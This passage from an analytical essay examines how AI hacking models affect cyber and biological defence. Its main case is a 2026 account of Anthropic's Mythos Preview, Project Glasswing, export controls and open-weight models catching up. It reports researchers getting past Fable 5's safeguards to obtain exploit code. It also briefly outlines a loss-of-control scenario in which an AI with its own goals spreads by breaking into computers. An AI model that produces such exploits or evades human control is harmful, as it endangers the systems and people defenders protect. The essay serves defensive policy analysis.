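| Changing encryption | Nearly every organisation | An estimated $7.1 billion for US federal systems, excluding national security | Under way since about 2016 |
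| Backups, isolated networks and recovery plans | Hospitals, utilities and other operators | Duplicate systems and regular drills | Fairly mature methods |

AI helps most with the first row. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them. Models have improved a great deal since then.

Installing fixes is going less well. The median time to install a fix rose from 32 days to 43 in a year, and the share of known exploited flaws that organisations had fully fixed fell from 38 percent to 26. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* adds that the median organisation faced about 50 percent more critical flaws. Some programmes for reporting bugs have closed because of backlogs, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. Help Net Security notes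 that the Verizon data predate the surge in AI-assisted bug hunting, so repair teams were already falling behind when it began.

CISA responded in June 2026 by telling federal agencies to concentrate on the worst flaws and fix the most dangerous within three days. It cited AI-assisted attackers as one reason, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). CyberScoop reports that at one large agency CISA studied, only 1 percent of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade.

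The directive can't help with a flaw that has no fix yet, and CISA cannot order private companies to follow it. Federal agencies must also replace old network devices, but CISA, the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre only encourage other organisations to do so. Yet private companies run much of the infrastructure whose failure would do the most harm.

Work to protect encryption from quantum computers started late despite a long warning. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break widely used encryption. The switch to methods designed to resist such computers began around 2016, according to The Information's *NSA Advises Immediate Switch to Post-Quantum Cryptography After AI Findings*. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that a 2026 executive order moved the federal deadline for finishing from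 2035 to 2030. So the work started about 22 years after the warning and will take about 14 years if it finishes on time.

Defenders have less time to prepare when data must stay secret for years. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the NSA's view that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. If a message has to stay secret for ten years, its sender needs the new encryption at least ten years before anyone can break the old kind. The condition for such data is W + L > D + S, where S is how long the data must stay secret.

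On 2 December 2026 the US government announced that several AI companies had made discoveries affecting encryption in current use, although it saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic's discovery weakened the mathematics behind two of the new, quantum-resistant standards. It does not break them in practice, but organisations that finish switching to them might have to switch again. Otto writes that officials therefore care as much about how easily an organisation can replace its encryption as about how strong the encryption is. Encryption that is easy to replace would shorten D the next time somebody finds a weakness.

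### Biological defences

Screening DNA orders is the main avoidance measure in biology. It is fairly cheap, since it takes a software check and some staff to review suspicious orders, but it does nothing once a pathogen is spreading.

The next defence is to detect outbreaks early, which health agencies can do by testing sewage, travellers and hospital patients. Many countries expanded such testing during the COVID-19 pandemic, but tests for a known virus will miss a new one. Catching an engineered pathogen may require reading all the genetic material in a sample. This costs more, and agencies have to keep doing it for years without finding anything.

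Masks and respirators work against airborne diseases, including ones nobody has identified yet. If a reusable respirator costs $30, a government could buy one for each of 50 million essential workers for $1.5 billion. A country with enough manufacturing capacity could do this within a 13-month buffer, without any scientific breakthrough.

Vaccines take longer, and work on a specific one can't start until scientists know the pathogen. The first COVID-19 vaccine to complete large trials took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genome to its first emergency authorisation. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine research, wants to reduce this to 100 days. Governments can use the buffer to build factories, plan trials and develop vaccine designs that researchers can adapt quickly. In August 2025, the US government instead cancelled nearly $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines,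 which are among the fastest to adapt. The respirators would have to hold back an outbreak until a vaccine was ready.

It is uncertain how well these measures would work against a deliberate attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested, and finds little concrete evidence of how well most measures work against AI-related harm. Experience with natural outbreaks is only a partial guide, because an attacker can choose a pathogen that existing drugs do not treat.

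Funding is also short, partly because everyone benefits from preventing a pandemic, so no single company has much reason to pay for it. Generous and colleagues, who work at or with the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, also describe a "deep reluctance" to spend on threats that may never materialise. The British government's AI Security Institute has offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged far more than the Institute, $25 billion, but that money covers other causes as well as resilience. By comparison, Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27 percent of spending on climate change goes to adaptation.

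### Whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model

The *offence-defence balance* is the relative advantage of attackers and defenders. A model that finds software flaws helps both, but the side it helps more can change as the model improves.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders have equally good models, each of which independently finds a fraction f of the flaws. Defenders go first and fix everything they find. Attackers then find 100 × f × (1 − f) flaws, shown in the second column below. The third column shows the number they find if defenders fix only half of what they find.

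| Share of flaws each side finds | Attackers' usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Attackers' usable flaws if defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

If defenders fix every flaw, better models help attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). But attackers keep gaining if repairs don't keep up, however good the defenders' model is. The slow installation of fixes is so worrying because better AI for finding flaws could leave organisations less safe unless they also repair flaws faster.

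Two copies of the same model would tend to find the same flaws, which helps whoever uses the model first. A defender with early access can remove most of what an attacker would later find. Defenders can also test their software before releasing it. But attackers may need only one usable flaw, and they can use a published fix to learn where to look in systems whose owners have not installed it.

Attackers can also check their work more easily than defenders can. Generous and colleagues point out that AI can make an enormous number of attempts at a problem when each answer is easy to test. An attacker can often see at once whether a break-in worked, while a power company has to make sure that a repair will not shut down its turbines.

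Biology probably favours attackers more. A terrorist needs one pathogen that works, while defenders need to detect it, develop a treatment, prove it is safe and get it to millions of people. AI can speed up drug design much more easily than drug trials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one study that found that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Respirators and clean air are among the best exceptions to this advantage, because defenders can use them without matching the attacker's knowledge.

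### The broader case for resilience

Slow institutions are central to the thinking of Kapoor and colleagues. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* charts people's views by whether they take seriously AI's power to transform society and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects. Many AI executives, and some of their strongest critics, take only AI's power seriously. They expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles, so the critics concentrate on slowing the technology. Others take only the obstacles seriously and want AI to fit existing professions and rules.

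Kapoor and colleagues say yes to both. Their example is medicine, where clinical trials may hold up new treatments even if AI discovers drugs much faster. They want to ask how trials could become faster without becoming less safe, rather than conclude, as some people do, that AI will change little. They have founded a research organisation, STABL, to study such questions.

Building resilience means shortening the time it takes to put defences in place. A faster way to approve vaccines, or to buy new equipment for waterworks, would help with many threats, including ones nobody has foreseen. But the obstacles that slow defences also slow the reforms meant to speed them up. A criminal group can adopt a new model in an afternoon, while a hospital may need a budget, a contract and staff training. If the spread of AI depends on how fast organisations can change, this may delay defenders more than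 attackers. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can gain valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack. He has in mind physical infrastructure, protection from disease, computer security and tools for judging information. He prefers defences that people can use without handing control to a central authority, such as air filters and secure open-source software.

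The idea avoids much of the surveillance that permanent restrictions would need. It works less well for technologies that help both attackers and defenders, such as a model that finds software flaws, because the effect then depends on who gets the model first and how fast they use it. In January 2025 Buterin also suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years in an emergency. If AI stopped advancing and spreading during that time, the cut would extend a 13-month buffer to between 25 and 37 months. That is long enough to replace ageing network devices but not industrial control systems.

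### When there is too little time

Faster AI progress shortens the buffer. If experts can foresee only the next step in capability, and models reach it in half the time, the warning is half as long. Suppose progress everywhere sped up 1.9-fold, METR's estimate for Anthropic since October 2025. Six months of warning would shrink to about three. Defenders would have about ten months in total if the lag stayed at seven months, or just under seven if it shrank in proportion. They could still install software fixes in time, but could no longer complete a year-long replacement.

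AI can speed up some of the defenders' work, but not equipment deliveries or budget votes. These delays are worst in defence programmes. Generous and colleagues note that even modest changes to American nuclear warheads usually take a decade, and that planners could once assume science would not change too much in that time.

The buffer can also disappear without warning. Toner suggests that someone could discover a technique that makes already released models much better at hacking. Anyone who had downloaded such a model could use the technique as soon as it became public.

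Several threats may arrive together. Two projects that each take a year can both be finished within a 13-month buffer if different people do them, but they take two years if both need the same scarce engineers. Toner is pessimistic about society's chances if new kinds of misuse coincide with economic disruption and an international crisis within a few years.

Some harms have no cheap defence. Generous and colleagues considered rapid medical countermeasures, safeguards in models and stronger efforts against proliferation, but found no satisfactory answer to small groups gaining the means to do enormous harm. In such cases, preparation can reduce deaths but may not make the capability safe to release. The argument for restricting it is then much stronger, even if the restriction will eventually fail.

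Toner also leaves loss of control over AI out of her argument. She writes that societies have often adapted to powerful tools in the hands of bad people, but have no experience with machines that are smarter than everyone. Bernardi and colleagues include one form of this problem, in which institutions gradually hand their decisions to AI. They suggest requiring human approval for important decisions, auditing those decisions, and removing AI systems that decide badly. These measures assume people can still remove the system. Punishment, one of the main ways to discourage human attackers, might not work on an AI with goals of its own. Better computer security would still help, because an AI trying to spread would have to break into the same computers as a human hacker.

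### Why resilience needs a lead too

Early access to a model helps defenders only if attackers don't have an equally good one. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing new models in stages and giving defenders access to the strongest ones, so that they can fix flaws faster than people with widely available models can exploit them. If the first developer to reach a dangerous ability published the model's weights the same day, L would be zero, and defenders would have only their six months of warning, when no model with that ability yet existed to help them.

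Defenders can prepare in the time between the first model with a dangerous capability and the first such model that anyone can get. That time doesn't have to come from one country's lead over another. A Chinese company could also provide it by holding back a model and letting defenders everywhere use it first, though American power companies might not trust the model or get access to it. But the best open-weight models are currently Chinese, so the American lead over China largely determines how long American defenders have.

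A developer that uses its lead this way gives up sales while it holds the model back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Each additional partner broadens the defence but also creates another chance for a leak. If the developer waits for slow organisations to finish their repairs, it may lose its lead first.

How long defenders need a lead depends on the kind of defence. An AI system that watches a network for intruders may have to stay better than the attackers' AI with every new generation of models. A respirator keeps working after the lead is gone, and so does old software that has been rewritten in a language that prevents a whole class of flaws, a process DARPA is trying to automate. A country that expects to lose its lead should therefore use early access first for defences that will outlast it.

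## What happened when cyber-capable models were held back in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it considered too good at hacking to sell to the public, and gave it to selected defenders instead. The events that followed are the closest thing so far to a test of whether a lead of a few months is worth having.

### From Project Glasswing to the June withdrawal

Claude Mythos Preview could find flaws in software and write *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to crash or break into a system. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes it as better at both than all but the most skilled humans. Within a few weeks it had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

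Defenders got the model through Project Glasswing. At launch, eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, had access, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the programme later grew by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) calls this kind of arrangement "differential access", because defenders get a capability that others do not.

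On 21 April Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview without authorisation since its release, apparently with help from someone at one of Anthropic's contractors. The group had not used it for cyberattacks, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems, The Next Web reported. The public knows about the group because its members gave journalists a demonstration, which a foreign intelligence service would not have done.

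On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with filters to block requests that look like hacking. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. The public had waited nine weeks for a model of this class and received it without its hacking abilities.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government did not publish the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the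 security concern, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

Fable 5 was held back because Amazon researchers reported getting past its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The model had pointed out several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the researchers' method more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often.

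On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) found it unclear why officials had changed their minds. Anthropic promised the government earlier access for testing, quicker warnings about misuse, and computing power for research.

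For two weeks, an order meant to protect national security kept defenders from using the best defensive tool. The harm was probably small, because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models and partners could presumably go back to Mythos Preview. But the order took effect the evening it arrived, and Anthropic was still arranging access for partners abroad when the controls ended. European banks that build their defences around an American model now know they can lose it overnight.

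Other vetted-access schemes have followed. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. However, OpenAI had put GPT-5.6 Sol on general sale by 9 July. In October Anthropic opened a scheme with three access levels that security teams can apply for, and moved the Glasswing partners into it.

### How long the head start lasted

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to break into. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. A full takeover involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover.

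| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full takeovers in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | Not released | 22 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, partners' version | April, to partners | – | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July | 17 | 1 |
| Best American models tested by July | – | 28.5 | 6 to 7 |

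The result for the partners' version comes from a second test in May, which The Decoder covered. The range has no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a takeover shows only that a model can attack a small, poorly defended network.

OpenAI, the closest rival, released GPT-5.5 later in April. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares the two models on a combination of about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, so it trailed Mythos Preview by roughly four months of normal progress. Many people had thought the two were equal, some because they compared GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good, and others because they relied on tests where both models scored near the maximum.

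A closed rival model does not end the head start by itself, because its developer can block dangerous requests and ban users. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, switched these safeguards off when testing the American models, so those models' scores overstate what a criminal with an ordinary account could get from them. The testers did not have to do this for Kimi K3, because they found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

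AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then found that Moonshot's October model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges with stronger security. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Mythos 5 is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so Kimi K3.1 Pro had presumably caught up with Mythos Preview too.

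How long the head start lasted therefore depends on what counts as the end of it:

| Event | Date | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders use Mythos Preview itself | April | Almost none |
| OpenAI sells a model about as good as the early version | Late April | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Weights published for a model that completes The Last Ones once in ten attempts | 27 July | 16 weeks |
| Weights published for a model comparable to Mythos 5 | November | About 7 months |

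The third row may matter more than it seems to, because a model that succeeds on average once in ten attempts has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Failures in a simulation use only computing power, but on a real network somebody might notice them. I would put the head start at seven months against a capable attacker who needs reliability, and four months against one who can tolerate failures.

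### Cyber ability and general ability

Kimi K3 was four to five months behind on general ability in July, but its cyber results were uneven. It averaged about the same on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months old. It did much worse at writing exploits. Given 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, it never produced an exploit that gave full control, while the leading models averaged 20.

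According to The Decoder, this pattern supports the allegation that Moonshot distilled Claude, because Claude's refusals would have kept most exploits out of the copied answers. But the same pattern would appear if Moonshot had concentrated on other kinds of programming.

By October any such handicap had shrunk. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its general lag was about six months. It could still be weaker at writing exploits, because the ranges test a whole attack rather than that skill alone. Barry's separate analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The estimates suggest that refusing to answer hacking questions delayed the spread of one skill for a while, but that hacking ability overall spreads about as fast as general ability.

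Meanwhile, the closed models had improved. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, took over AISI's hardest range in every run they completed. That range has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had never managed to take it over. The newer models therefore gave defenders a new head start before they had finished using the previous one.

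### What defenders did with the time

The partners found flaws quickly. By 22 May they had found more than ten thousand that they rated high or critical in severity, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

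Public records are consistent with this. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws published by 21 large organisations and found 142 percent more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent more in May. Anthropic did not say how many of the ten thousand flaws the partners found had been fixed.

The record is better for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count, and Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, preserved some of the figures from May:

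| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the backlog tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the existing backlog.

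The true number of fixes is probably higher, because some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it. Anthropic also says a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, although that average presumably excludes flaws that remain unfixed. Users are protected only once they install the fix.

People are the bottleneck at each stage. Anthropic pays six security firms to check what its models find, because maintainers already receive large numbers of worthless AI-written reports. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and confirmed 6,009. Only 1,862 of those had reached the maintainers. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports without this check. Some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

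Companies repair their own software much faster than open-source maintainers do. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have fixed by November with help from the best models. Access to Mythos Preview seems to have mattered less than having staff who were able and allowed to change the code.

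Outsiders have found problems with Anthropic's figures for Project Glasswing. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's summary with its detailed ledger about five months into the project. The summary listed 421 fixes, while the ledger listed 202. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Garrity, who works for a company that sells data on software flaws, still considers cyber-capable models very valuable for finding such flaws. Schneier, a well-known security expert, is harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He finds the data "fishy" and objects to being told "trust us".

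Anthropic keeps the details of unfixed flaws secret because describing them would help attackers. To partly offset this secrecy, it publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding when it records it. Once the details are public, anyone can check them against the fingerprint. A match proves that Anthropic had the finding when it published the fingerprint and has not altered it since, but not that the flaw is serious.

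### Whether defenders needed the restricted model

Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview a clear leap in exploiting software flaws, but is unsure whether it is also a leap in finding them, because Glasswing brought a surge in spending as well as a new model. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, added to that spending. AISLE, a security start-up, says that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, which other AI systems had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

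If older models could have found most of the flaws, defenders with enough money and organisation could have started earlier without any lead. In that case, attackers could have used older models to find the flaws too, so holding Mythos Preview back would have helped mainly by keeping its ability to write exploits away from them.

The better model did have one advantage for defenders that benchmarks may miss. It can show that a flaw is real by writing a working exploit, so people have fewer false alarms to deal with. That saves time for the people checking reported flaws, which matters most when checking is the bottleneck.

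### What attackers did in the meantime

Much less is known about this. Anthropic's May update describes only one attack that the model helped to stop, a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million at a partner bank.

In late October so many critical flaws became public that people began to speak of "Black October". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, saw it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise (Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). However, a published flaw has not necessarily been exploited, and a successful search by defenders would also produce a wave of disclosures. Lambert thinks the strain on emergency response teams looks like "the system working". A suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance followed, though he cautions that such exchanges had often been hacked before.

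Black October also came before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Attackers could not run a model of that level on their own computers, without a company monitoring them, until November. The attacks of 2027 will show whether defenders made good use of their seven months. A low number of attacks in December would not be enough evidence that they did.

### What a lead of months was worth

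The episode counts against the premise that an eroding lead is worth little. Mozilla's 271 repairs protect Firefox users just as well now that others have similar models. A temporary lead was enough to make those repairs possible because Anthropic held its model back and no rival immediately published the weights of a similar one. OpenAI was weeks to months behind but kept its weights private. If Moonshot had been as close, defenders might have had until May instead of November.

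The backlog makes a longer lead look less attractive, at least for open-source software. Of the reported flaws, 88 percent are not known to have been fixed. Another six months would have helped, but more people to check and repair code would probably have helped more. Funding for maintainers also does not depend on who leads in AI.

This result does not justify expecting the same from a head start in other fields. In cybersecurity, unlike in biology, the dangerous model does much of the defensive work, and a repair can be copied to millions of machines at almost no cost. The result also depended on a developer that was willing to wait. Anthropic gave up sales by waiting, but it also had commercial and political reasons to present both the danger and the programme as large. Schneier calls Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", and the company cites the model as a reason for America to keep "a decisive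 lead". AISI's tests and the public records of flaws do not depend on Anthropic's word, but they measure what models can do and what defenders found, not how many attacks the head start prevented.

No one can also observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. The closest comparison is GPT-5.5, which was about as good as the early version of Mythos Preview and went on sale within weeks. No catastrophe followed, as sceptics pointed out to Epoch AI's readers and others. Perhaps OpenAI's safeguards worked, or perhaps a model at that level was less dangerous than Anthropic feared. These explanations have opposite implications for how much a developer should give up to hold back the next model.
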